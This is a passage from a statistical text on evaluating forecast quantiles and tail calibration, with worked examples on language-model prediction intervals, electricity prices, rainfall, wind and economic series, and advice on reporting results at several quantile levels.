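Language models also set their ranges too narrow on ordinary numerical questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions generated from news articles, such as the size of the year's shortfall in silver supply. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a median and a 90% prediction interval.

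The share of outcomes that fell within the intervals ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model fell at least 11 percentage points short of the nominal level, which is too much to be chance over 1,000 questions. Newer models generally did better than the same company's earlier ones. For the three models tested at several confidence levels, the gap between nominal and actual coverage widened as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%. When the prompt didn't state the level, coverage for GPT-5.4 fell from 75% to 68%.

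This result is compatible with the overshooting that Merrill and colleagues describe. The two studies agree on exceedance rates, by which the 90th percentiles in the May study were also too low on average. Some overshoots in that study were large enough to worsen the stronger models' CRPS, but exceedance rates don't measure the size of an overshoot. News questions also lead to fewer such errors, since most don't require a model to extend exponential growth over many months.

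The score that Qin and Andriushchenko use alongside coverage gives only a light penalty to upper bounds that are far too high. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it, with both measured in logarithms. For a 90% interval, the penalty for an outcome above the upper bound is 20 times the logarithm of the outcome divided by the bound. An outcome 41% above the bound therefore adds about as much to the score as raising the bound by a factor of 1,000. The CRPS in raw units would usually penalize the thousandfold increase more. A planner might well prefer the logarithmic score here, because a forecast of a billion patients is obviously wrong, while a bound that the outcome will exceed by 41% looks reasonable.

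*QuantSightBench* does not separate misses above the interval from misses below it. If the intervals were meant to be central, 5% of outcomes should fall on each side. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals missed 20.9% of outcomes, so more than 10% fell on at least one side, and for DeepSeek v3.2 more than 19% did, but we don't know which side. The prompt did not ask for equal probabilities on both sides, so the upper bound need not be a 95th percentile. Qin and Andriushchenko also do not report how many outcomes exceeded the medians, which would help show whether the intervals were too narrow or off-centre.

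Reported coverage falls with the size of the answer. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The comparison groups questions by their outcomes, which can make even a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, so the drop may or may not reflect a specific weakness with large numbers. Grouping questions by the stated median would avoid this problem.

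## Judging forecasts on extreme outcomes

Grouping the *QuantSightBench* questions by their answers can mislead because every outcome depends partly on chance. An evaluator who selects the highest outcomes therefore also selects the cases where chance pushed the outcome higher than anyone could have forecast.

An ideal forecaster of independent standard normal outcomes puts the 95th percentile at 1.645 every time, and 5% of outcomes exceed it. But if an evaluator looks only at outcomes above 2, all of them lie above the stated 95th percentile, and so outside the central 90% interval, even though nobody could improve on the forecast. If another forecaster always put the 95th percentile at 4, more than 99% of these outcomes would fall below it, but that forecaster would be badly miscalibrated.

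### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, observe that public debate about forecasts often starts only after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, for example, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, always predicting one becomes a good strategy, and a skilful forecaster will look worse than an alarmist.

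Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, μ, with variance 1/3, and random noise with variance 2/3, so the outcomes as a whole follow a standard normal distribution. The perfect forecaster knows μ and states the correct distribution around it. The unconditional forecaster always states the standard normal distribution. The extremist also knows μ but shifts every forecast up by 2.5.

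| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

Lower scores are better, and the extremist's score over all outcomes is more than four times the perfect forecaster's. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the best score of the three forecasters.

Noise usually accounts for much of the height of very high outcomes. When the outcome is 3, μ is only 1 on average, so the perfect forecast is centred about 2 too low and the extremist's about 0.5 too high. Nobody could have known in advance that the noise would be so large in these cases.

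The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is no longer proper when it is computed only on outcomes above a threshold. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting how outcomes are distributed given that they exceed the threshold, which treats an extreme outcome as certain.

The selection does less harm when outcomes are more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster had the best score even on the extreme outcomes, because μ almost determined the outcome. The ranking reversed only when the noise was large enough.

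Grouping cases by the forecast avoids the problem. An evaluator can take all cases in which a forecaster put the 95th percentile above some high value, and 5% of outcomes should still exceed that percentile. Threshold-weighted scores also avoid the problem, because they include every case. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster again ranked first on such a score, and the extremist ranked far behind.

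### British electricity prices

The dilemma can easily affect how real results are read, as a recent comparison of price forecasts shows. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) evaluated forecasts of the hourly price in Great Britain's day-ahead electricity auction for all 8,759 hours of 2025. The highest quantile level was 0.95.

The study compared several kinds of model. Linear quantile regression predicts each quantile as a weighted sum of inputs such as expected demand, wind and gas prices. LEAR, the standard benchmark in this field, uses regressions on past prices and on forecasts of demand and renewable output. The study converts LEAR's point forecasts into quantiles. A quantile forest uses decision trees to find past hours with similar conditions and takes its quantiles from the prices in those hours. The neural network is designed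 for sequences and learns each quantile by minimising pinball loss.

| Model | CRPS (£ per MWh) | Coverage of the 90% interval, all hours | Coverage, 52 hours above £200 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 8% |
| Standard benchmark (LEAR) | 6.52 | 89.3% | 6% |
| Quantile forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 71% |
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 12% |

Agrawal and O'Sullivan conclude that the standard benchmark failed almost completely in the hours that matter most, despite its near-nominal overall coverage. That doesn't follow from the 6% coverage in those hours, because a calibrated 90% interval need not cover 90% of the most expensive hours. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 438 of the 8,759 prices should exceed the forecast 95th percentile, and all 52 prices above £200 could be among them.

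This happened with the neural network. Its 95th percentile was well calibrated overall, since 4.7% of prices, or about 410, exceeded it. The 46 prices above £200 that its intervals missed were only about a ninth of these.

The selected hours have no nominal coverage rate, because the best achievable rate depends on how predictable the price spikes were. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's 95th percentile covers about 33% of outcomes above 2. It would cover none of them if outcomes had no predictable part and all of them if outcomes had no noise.

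Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite the forecaster's dilemma, and they chose the £200 threshold before examining the test period. This kept them from picking a threshold that favoured one model, but the dilemma remains because they still selected the hours by their outcomes.

Adding £100 to every upper quantile would also raise coverage in those hours, so the gap between 12% and 71% doesn't prove that the forest is better either. The pinball loss over all hours is better evidence because it penalises needlessly high quantiles. The forest's loss was 1.95 at the 90th percentile, against 2.05 for the network, and 1.22 at the 95th, against 1.39. From the 10th to the 80th percentile, the network had the lower loss. It also had a slightly lower CRPS, though chance could explain that difference. Someone who needed the 95th percentile and chose by CRPS would therefore have picked the network, the worse model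 at that percentile.

Even this advantage may depend on a few hours. Summed over the year, the difference in loss at the 95th percentile is about £1,500 per MWh. The forest's loss would fall by that much if its 95th percentile were £30 closer to the price, on average, in the 52 most expensive hours. High prices were concentrated in January, so these hours probably come from only a few separate episodes. The study covers one market and one test year, and it does not test whether the differences at the upper quantiles are statistically significant.

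The result is plausible given how the models work. The forest draws on actual prices from the past 364 days, so a recent spike can reappear in its upper quantiles when similar conditions return. The network learned a smooth relationship from two years of data that contained few spikes. But the forest cannot forecast a price higher than any in its window. The highest price of 2024 was £430, so the forest could not have forecast the first price above that level in 2025, when the maximum reached £620.

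A sounder check of coverage would group hours by something known the day before, such as the demand expected to remain after wind and solar output. In 2023 and 2024, prices exceeded £150 in about 40% of the hours when this expected demand was at least 30 gigawatts. Across all hours in this high-demand group, a conditionally calibrated 90% interval should cover 90% of prices.

### Recalibration and combination

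Agrawal and O'Sullivan tried two ways of improving the network's intervals. Conformal recalibration uses earlier errors to shift each bound separately, as in the method of Cuonzo and Deliu. The fixed version used errors from July to December 2024, and the rolling version used those from the latest 60 days available.

The other approach, quantile regression averaging, combines several models. For each quantile level, it finds the weights on the models' earlier forecasts that minimise pinball loss at that level, so a model can have more weight in the tail than in the centre.

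| Forecast | Coverage of the 90% interval, all hours | Hours above £200 covered, of 52 | Average width (£) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 6 | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| With fixed recalibration | 91.2% | 6 | 34.3 | 51.3 |
| With rolling recalibration | 90.0% | 10 | 34.1 | 51.7 |
| Network and forest combined | 89.3% | 34 | 32.8 | 44.1 |
| Network, forest and LEAR combined | 90.0% | 34 | 32.8 | 44.1 |

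The interval score combines an interval's width with a penalty for misses. It equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so lower is better. *QuantSightBench* also combines width with a penalty for misses, but uses logarithms.

Rolling recalibration brought overall coverage to exactly 90% and raised the 80% interval's coverage from 77.8% to 80.1%. Agrawal and O'Sullivan count the low coverage above £200 as a failure that recalibration could not fix. But before recalibration, slightly fewer than 5% of prices exceeded the network's 95th percentile, so it needed no upward correction. After rolling recalibration, 5.2% of prices exceeded it, about as close to 5% as before.

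Like isotonic recalibration, the method applies the same correction to every hour of the day, so it adds no information about when high prices will occur.

Combining the models did add such information. The fitted weights were larger for the forest at the lowest and highest quantile levels and for the network in the centre. At the 95th percentile, the combined forecast had a pinball loss of 1.15, compared with 1.22 for the forest and 1.39 for the network. Its intervals were hardly wider than the network's on average, but they widened when prices were high. From 2 to 8 January, which included a long run of high prices, the three-model combination's intervals averaged £51 in width, compared with £33 over the year.

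Adding LEAR to the other two models lowered the CRPS from 5.23 to 5.14 but left the loss at the 95th percentile unchanged. LEAR mainly improved the centre of the distribution, so a better average score again did not indicate a better forecast of the upper tail.

### Tail calibration step by step

An evaluator can examine extreme outcomes separately if the comparison accounts for how they were selected. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) divide this task into assessing how often outcomes exceed a high threshold, which they call occurrence, and how far outcomes exceed it, which they call severity.

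To apply the check to the hospital example, an evaluator takes 200 weekly forecasts, each a full distribution F, and chooses a threshold t of 40,000 admissions.

1. For every week, note the forecast probability of more than 40,000 admissions, which is 1 − F(t). Include the weeks in which admissions stayed low.
2. Add up these 200 probabilities. If they total 8, the forecasts imply about eight weeks above the threshold.
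3. Divide the actual number of such weeks by this total to get the occurrence ratio. If there were 12, the ratio is 12/8 = 1.5, so high outcomes occurred more often than forecast.
4. For each of the 12 weeks, keep only the part of the forecast distribution above 40,000 and rescale it so that its total probability is 1. This gives the excess distribution.
5. Find where the outcome fell in that distribution. The result is the excess PIT.
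6. Check whether the excess PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In symbols, the excess distribution gives the forecast probability that an outcome exceeds t by no more than x, provided that it exceeds t at all:

Fₜ(x) = [F(t + x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The excess PIT of an outcome y above the threshold is therefore

z = [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

If a forecast gave a 4% probability of more than 40,000 admissions and a 1% probability of more than 50,000, and exactly 50,000 patients arrived, the excess PIT value would be z = (0.99 − 0.96)/0.04 = 0.75. This means the forecaster expected three-quarters of the weeks above 40,000 to be no worse than this one. Many values near 1 would mean that the forecast tail is too light, and many near 0 would mean that it is too heavy.

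Step 4 selects weeks by their outcomes, but this does not penalize a good forecaster, because the step compares each outcome with the forecast given that admissions passed the threshold, not with the original 90% interval. For example, the ideal forecaster of standard normal outcomes gives a 2.3% probability to outcomes above 2 and expects half of those to lie below 2.28. Both predictions are correct, so this forecaster passes, even though the 90% interval covers none of the selected outcomes.

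In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the occurrence ratio shows that the extremist overpredicts high outcomes. On average, the extremist gives an 80% probability to an outcome above 1.64, but only 5% of outcomes are that high, so the ratio is about 0.06.

Allen and colleagues call a forecast tail calibrated if, as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the excess PIT values become evenly spread. They use the PIT because comparing overshoots in the original units could be uninformative. In a heavy tail, the probability that an outcome above the threshold lands within any fixed distance of it falls to zero as the threshold rises, so two quite different heavy tails would seem to agree.

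With real data, the evaluator has to use a finite threshold. It should be high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave enough outcomes to analyse. The threshold can vary between forecasts, for example by place or season.

### Why occurrence and severity are both needed

Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed" forecaster who predicts perfectly how often outcomes exceed any threshold, but not by how much they exceed it. Each outcome follows an exponential distribution whose scale varies from case to case. The forecaster also states an exponential distribution, but draws its scale independently from the same distribution as the true scale.

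Averaged over all cases, the forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is correct, so the occurrence ratio is 1. The severity check fails because very high outcomes usually occur when the true scale is large, but the stated scale is no larger than usual in those cases. The forecaster therefore expects much smaller overshoots than occur.

The error can be large. If the scales vary so that the outcomes have a tail index of 4, and the threshold is the 99th percentile of all outcomes, about 47% of outcomes above it would have an excess PIT over 0.9, compared with 10% for a calibrated forecaster. At the 99.9th percentile, the share would be about 63%, and it approaches 100% as the threshold rises further.

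The opposite failure, a tail with the right shape but too much total probability, is easier to construct. A forecaster could double the true probability of every outcome above a threshold and lower the probabilities below it to compensate. The excess PIT values would still spread evenly, but outcomes above the threshold would occur only half as often as forecast.

An ordinary PIT histogram cannot replace these checks. Allen and colleagues show this with a variant of the unfocused forecaster. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forecaster spreads half of the probability evenly over that range. The other half goes to either the range from −1 to 0 or the range from 1 to 2, chosen by coin toss. Over many cases, the PIT values are uniform, but the forecaster gives outcomes above 0.9 an average probability of 30%, when only 10% of outcomes are that high.

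Forecasts can be correct above the threshold and wrong everywhere below it, so a tail check does not replace the ordinary calibration check. Checking all forecasts together can hide errors in the tail, as it can elsewhere. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the tail checks within groups defined by information that forecasters could have had.

### Forecasts of heavy rain

Allen and colleagues applied the method to 81,548 one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The raw forecasts were ensembles of 51 simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of earlier measurements.

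They compared the raw ensemble with three continuous distributions. One simply smoothed the ensemble with a logistic distribution, whose tails are exponential. The other two used past forecasts and measurements to correct the ensemble's average and spread, one with a logistic distribution and the other with a generalised extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail.

| Forecast | Overall calibration | Calibration in the upper tail |
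|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Too narrow and too wet | Very poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | Worse than the raw ensemble | Better than the raw ensemble, but still poor |
| Corrected, logistic | Much improved | Poor, with a tail that was too light |
| Corrected, extreme value | Much improved | Close to calibrated |

The two corrected forecasts looked similar on the usual measures. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better than the extreme value version's, so an evaluator who relied on that score would have chosen the version with the worse tail.

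Statistical tests give a less tidy result for the extreme value version than the table suggests. Allen and colleagues tested occurrence and severity separately.

| Threshold | p-value for occurrence | p-value for severity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At every threshold, one of the two tests rejects calibration at the 5% level. Tests on so many forecasts can detect small errors, so a rejection doesn't mean that the errors were large. The p-values are also probably too low, because the tests assume independent outcomes and one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations. The other three methods had p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 millimetres.

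### When two errors cancel in the combined plot

To show both conditions in one graph, Allen and colleagues plot a combined ratio:

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with an excess PIT of at most u) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t))

The sum runs over all forecasts. The ratio equals the occurrence ratio multiplied by the share of excess PIT values that are at most u. For calibrated forecasts, the ratio should be close to u for every u from 0 to 1, so the curve should follow the diagonal.

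Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that errors in the two factors can offset each other. If the forecast tail is too heavy, outcomes exceed the threshold less often than forecast, so the occurrence ratio is below 1, which lowers the curve. Those that do exceed it overshoot by less than forecast, so too many excess PIT values are low, which raises the curve.

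In one simulation, outcomes are standard normal, the forecast is a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and the threshold is 1. The occurrence ratio is 0.82, and about 69% of the excess PIT values are at most 0.5, when 50% should be. Multiplying the occurrence ratio by this share gives a combined ratio of about 0.57 at u = 0.5, close to the correct value of 0.5, although both factors are clearly wrong. The full curve crosses the diagonal, and the forecast looks fairly well calibrated.

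Wessel and colleagues propose multiplying the occurrence ratio by a quantile of the excess PIT values instead:

Q(u) = occurrence ratio × the u-quantile of the excess PIT values

For a calibrated forecast this also equals u. If the tail is too heavy, both factors are too low, and if it is too light, both are too high, so the errors reinforce each other. In the same example, the median excess PIT is about 0.35 and Q(0.5) is about 0.29, well below 0.5. The new plot can still mislead if high outcomes occur more often than forecast but with smaller overshoots, a combination Wessel and colleagues consider less common. Plotting occurrence and severity separately avoids this problem.

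### Training for tail calibration

Forecasters can also use these measures while fitting a model. Wessel and colleagues did this for three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile.

All the models corrected an existing ensemble forecast. A linear model and a neural network predicted the centre and spread of a normal distribution cut off at zero. A generative model assumed no particular distribution and produced 250 samples for each forecast.

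With ordinary training, which minimises the CRPS, none of the three approaches was reliably calibrated for high winds. Wessel and colleagues trained the neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and good overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were severely wrong. Neither the CRPS nor the ordinary PIT values distinguished between them. The generative model also varied widely in the tail over 100 training runs, and every version was miscalibrated there.

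They then tried adding each of two terms to the CRPS. One was a tail penalty, the average distance between Q(u) and the diagonal, and the other was a threshold-weighted CRPS. They multiplied both terms by 5. The table shows how each addition changed the results on the test data. Negative numbers are improvements, and the figures for the neural network and the generative model compare averages over 100 versions.

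| Model | Addition | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.77% |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.09% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.12% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.11% |
| Generative | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +0.98% |
| Generative | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.15% |

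The tail penalty considerably improved the tail calibration of the linear and generative models but worsened their overall calibration. The linear model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, a large percentage partly because the error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. The penalty made almost no difference to the neural network on average. It helped the versions with the worst tails but slightly harmed some that were already good.

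The weighted CRPS offered the better trade-off in this study. It roughly halved tail miscalibration for all three models while barely worsening the ordinary CRPS. The comparison is inexact because the two additions are on different scales, so the same multiplier does not give them equal influence.

Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising only the uneven spread of the excess PIT values, without the occurrence ratio. The excess PIT values became more uniform, but every other measure got much worse. This penalty uses only cases in which the wind exceeded the threshold, so a model can reduce it while giving strong winds far too much or too little probability. Wessel and colleagues compare this to the forecaster's dilemma.

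## How to report results at several quantile levels

An evaluator can misjudge a forecaster by choosing the quantile levels, the test or the extreme cases after seeing the outcomes. With enough levels and groups to pick from, they can make almost any forecaster look good or bad. A fair evaluation therefore starts with a plan written before the outcomes arrive. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is an example of such an evaluation, for forecasts of cases and deaths.

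### Decisions to make in advance

The plan should settle five things:

1. The quantile levels. These include the median, the levels that planners rely on, at least one level in between, and the matching levels in the lower tail.
2. The highest level that the record can test.
3. The groups, defined by something forecasters knew when they made the forecast.
4. The tests, with a correction for running several of them.
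5. How to count an outcome that exactly equals a stated quantile.

The highest quantile level that can be tested depends on the expected number of exceedances, n × (1 − τ). Detecting a doubled exceedance rate takes about eight expected exceedances, so 400 independent forecasts can test levels up to about 0.98. At the 99th percentile, the same forecasts give only four expected exceedances, and a two-sided 5% test rejects calibration if nine or more outcomes exceed the percentile. That test would detect a tripled rate about 85% of the time, but a doubled rate only 41% of the time. The evaluator can still include the 99th percentile but should say that the test is likely to detect only large errors at that level.

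At the 99.9th percentile, the expected number of exceedances is 0.4 if the forecasts are calibrated. Five exceedances would therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration at that level, but zero would be only weak evidence of calibration.

Splitting the record into groups lowers the highest quantile level that the evaluator can test. If 100 of the 400 forecasts come from weeks when admissions were already rising, only one outcome in that group should exceed the 99th percentile. The evaluator should compare such groups at the 90th percentile and test the 99th only on the full record.

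Coverage calculated from very few outcomes supports almost no conclusion. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) reports coverage of 95% intervals for four age groups, ranging from 78.6% to 92.9%. Each figure is based on 14 daily outcomes from a single forecast, so the range is the difference between 11 and 13 covered days. The paper advises caution for this reason.

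The rule for handling ties, where an observation equals a forecast quantile, can decide the result of a calibration test. Resin (2023), in *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, fitted quantiles that were calibrated by construction but often equalled an observed value. The test used in Cooke's method, which counts every tie as below the quantile, gave a p-value of 0.0004. When Resin assigned the ties as favourably to the forecasts as possible, the p-value was 1. For counts such as hospital admissions, a simple compromise is to treat each tie as half an exceedance.

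### What to publish at each level

For each level, the evaluator should give the nominal rate, the number of exceedances, the empirical rate and its ratio to the nominal rate. The ratio matters most in the upper tail, where a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative error. Readers also need the direction of the error, stated in words such as "too low", and an interval for the true rate. The Wilson interval works reasonably well even for small counts:

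[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the empirical rate, n is the number of forecasts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If outcomes share causes, n should be the effective number of forecasts.

The two tails need separate rows because overall coverage can hide misses on one side, and because the risks in each tail may behave differently. Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026), in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, estimated how the 5th and 95th percentiles of 116 monthly US economic series moved between 1973 and 2023. For many measures of real activity, such as industrial production, the lower percentile varied widely over the business cycle while the upper one stayed fairly stable. For prices, the upper percentile tended to move more. A forecaster could therefore forecast one tail well and the other badly.

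A report that gives an overall score should also give the pinball loss at each quantile level. Resin compared three ways of predicting food spending from income, using data on 235 European working-class households from the 19th century. The prediction for each household came from a model fitted to all the others. The linear model fits a straight line for each quantile, and the log-linear model does the same after taking logarithms. The isotonic model assumes only that the quantile doesn't fall as income rises.

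| Quantile level (τ) | Linear | Log-linear | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.50 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| 0.90 | 15.0 | 14.9 | 17.8 |

The isotonic model has a slightly lower loss than the linear one at the median, but a 19% higher loss at the 90th percentile. It is more flexible and had overfitted, which hurt it most at the levels with the fewest outcomes beyond them.

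### A worked evaluation of 400 forecasts

The forecaster in the earlier example states a normal distribution with the correct quartiles, but outcomes follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. A typical record of 400 independent forecasts would give these results, with p-values from two-sided exact binomial tests.

| Quantile level (τ) | Expected above | Observed above | Empirical rate | Ratio to nominal | 95% interval for the rate | p-value |
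|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 1.0 | 45.1–54.9% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 1.0 | 21.0–29.5% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 48 | 12% | 1.2 | 9.2–15.6% | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 32 | 8% | 1.6 | 5.7–11.1% | 0.013 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 16 | 4% | 4.0 | 2.5–6.4% | below 0.0001 |

The first two levels match exactly, and the excess at the 90th percentile could easily be chance. The 99th percentile is clearly too low, because even the lower end of the interval is two and a half times the nominal rate.

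The 95th percentile is a borderline case. Its interval excludes 5%, and a test of that percentile alone would reject calibration, with a p-value of 0.013. But the evaluator ran five tests, and the usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.01. The p-value is just above that. If the plan had named only the three highest levels for testing, the threshold would have been 0.017 and the 95th percentile would have failed too. An evaluator who chose which levels to test after seeing the p-values could get either result.

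The rows are also not independent evidence, since an outcome above the 99th percentile is above all the lower ones too. The counts above the 95th and 99th percentiles are each 12 higher than expected. The number between the two is 16, exactly as expected, so the whole excess at the 95th percentile comes from outcomes above the 99th. Pearson's multinomial test, applied to the six ranges defined by the stated quantiles, gives a statistic of 37.9 against a critical value of 11.1, and the range above the 99th percentile contributes 36 of the 37.9.

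The evaluator should also print the pinball loss at the 99th percentile, because this forecaster's error barely changes the CRPS.

Because both distributions are symmetric, the lower tail would typically show the same pattern, with about 16 outcomes below the stated 1st percentile. A published evaluation should still print those rows, since readers can't assume symmetry. The verdict could then read:

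> Over 400 forecasts, outcomes fell below the median and the 75th percentile about as often as expected. However, 16 outcomes exceeded the 99th percentile instead of the expected 4, so the forecast 99th percentile is too low and planners should not rely on it. The 95th percentile is probably too low as well, although the evidence falls just short of statistical significance after correction for five tests. We have too few forecasts to confirm that any level above the 99th percentile is calibrated.

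### Plotting the results

The simplest graph, also called a coverage plot, shows observed shares against nominal shares. The failure in the worked example is hard to see on the usual scale from 0 to 100%, because the point for the 99th percentile lies only three percentage points below the diagonal, or three millimetres on a plot ten centimetres high. If 53% of outcomes exceeded the predicted median, the point for the median would lie just as far below the diagonal.

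The evaluator should plot the ratio of the empirical to the nominal exceedance rate on a logarithmic vertical axis, so that a doubled and a halved rate lie equally far from the line at 1. In the example, the 99th percentile stands out at 4. A logarithmic horizontal axis for the nominal rate also helps, because it gives the range from 10% to 1% as much room as the range from 1% to 0.1%. A count of zero has no position on a logarithmic axis, so the graph should show the upper end of its interval instead.

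A confidence band surrounds the observed curve and shows where the true rates may lie, while a consistency band surrounds the line of perfect calibration and shows how far a calibrated forecaster's results would stray by chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show directly whether chance alone could explain a deviation. With 400 forecasts, a 95% consistency band for the ratio runs from 0.90 to 1.10 at the median, but from 0.25 to 2 at the 99th percentile.

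A coverage plot pools all forecasts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles*, address this with a quantile reliability diagram, which covers one quantile level at a time. The horizontal axis shows the forecast quantile, and the vertical axis shows the same quantile estimated from the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. If the curve is at 36,000 admissions where the forecast 90th percentile is 30,000, the forecast was too low, because outcomes after similar forecasts had a 90th percentile of 36,000. A conditionally calibrated forecaster's curve follows the diagonal.

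To estimate the curve, the evaluator sorts the forecasts by stated value and fits the non-decreasing step function that minimises pinball loss. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does this by merging neighbouring forecasts into groups whenever their estimates would otherwise decrease. The data determine the groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose bins.

Resin describes a way to draw a 90% consistency band around the diagonal:

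1. Subtract each stated quantile from its outcome to get a residual.
2. Shift all the residuals by one constant so that the correct share lies above zero.
3. Draw residuals at random, with replacement, and add them to the stated quantiles to create artificial outcomes.
4. Fit the curve to these outcomes.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and mark the range that contains the middle 90% of the curves at each stated value.

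Resin calls the procedure crude. The procedure assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the forecast, an assumption that fails if volatility changes. For the household data, where spending varies more at higher incomes, the remedy was to resample residuals of the logarithms. The band also applies to each point separately, so a calibrated forecaster's curve will fall outside it at some point more than 10% of the time.

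The same fit splits the pinball loss into three parts:

average loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is how much the loss would fall if the forecaster replaced each stated quantile with the fitted value. Uncertainty is the loss from always stating the best constant quantile, and discrimination is how much the fitted values improve on that constant. The loss equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. At the 90th percentile of food spending, this is 6.0 − 49.5 + 61.3 = 17.8 for the isotonic model and 4.4 − 50.7 + 61.3 = 15.0 for the linear model. The isotonic model was therefore less calibrated and worse at distinguishing high-spending households from others.

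These diagrams are least useful at the highest levels. If the algorithm forms a group of fewer than 100 forecasts at the 99th percentile, the fitted value is close to the largest residual or outcome in that group, and one extreme week can move the curve a long way. With 400 forecasts, it is more sensible to use a diagram for the 90th percentile and a simple count for the 99th.

### Testing levels and horizons together

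Forecasters often publish forecasts at several horizons as well as several quantile levels, which multiplies the number of tests. Three quantile levels at ten horizons give 30 tests. If the tests were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 79% chance of failing at least one at the 5% significance level.

Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2024), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, replace these with a single test. For each level τ and horizon h, they run a quantile regression of the outcomes on the stated quantiles:

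τ-quantile of the outcome = a + b × stated quantile

If the stated quantiles need no correction, a is 0 and b is 1 in every regression. The test combines the deviations from these values into one statistic. Fosten and colleagues find its critical value by resampling the record in blocks of consecutive periods, which preserves much of the dependence over time. If the test rejects calibration, the individual regressions show which levels and horizons contributed most.

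A slope other than 1 can reveal errors that don't show up in the exceedance count. Suppose the fitted 99th percentile of losses is 1 + 0.6 × the stated value, with both in percent. A stated loss of 1.5% should then have been 1.9%, while a stated loss of 5% should have been 4%. The forecasts understate risk when they are low and overstate it when they are high, but the overall exceedance rate could still be correct.

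Fosten and colleagues found this pattern in forecasts of S&P 500 returns from a GARCH model. They tested the 1st, 2.5th and 5th percentiles of returns (the 99th, 97.5th and 95th percentiles of losses) at horizons from one to ten trading days. The joint test rejected the forecasts, and the errors were larger at longer horizons and more extreme percentiles. At every horizon and percentile, the forecasts tended to understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in stressful ones.

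They also tested forecasts of four US economic series together. The joint test again rejected calibration, but the miscalibration was in the inflation series, not in industrial production or employment growth. Calibration was again worse at the most extreme level. A user of the employment forecasts could not have learned from the joint test alone that those forecasts were sound, so the evaluator should publish the separate results too.

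### Forecasts of asylum applications

*Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) comes close to the reporting format recommended here. Zens and Bijak forecast monthly applications in the 27 EU countries. They argue that planners need upper quantiles because underestimating arrivals can cause humanitarian bottlenecks, while overestimating them mostly leaves beds empty for a time. At each horizon, they made 100 forecasts per country, each from a model fitted to the preceding 113 months.

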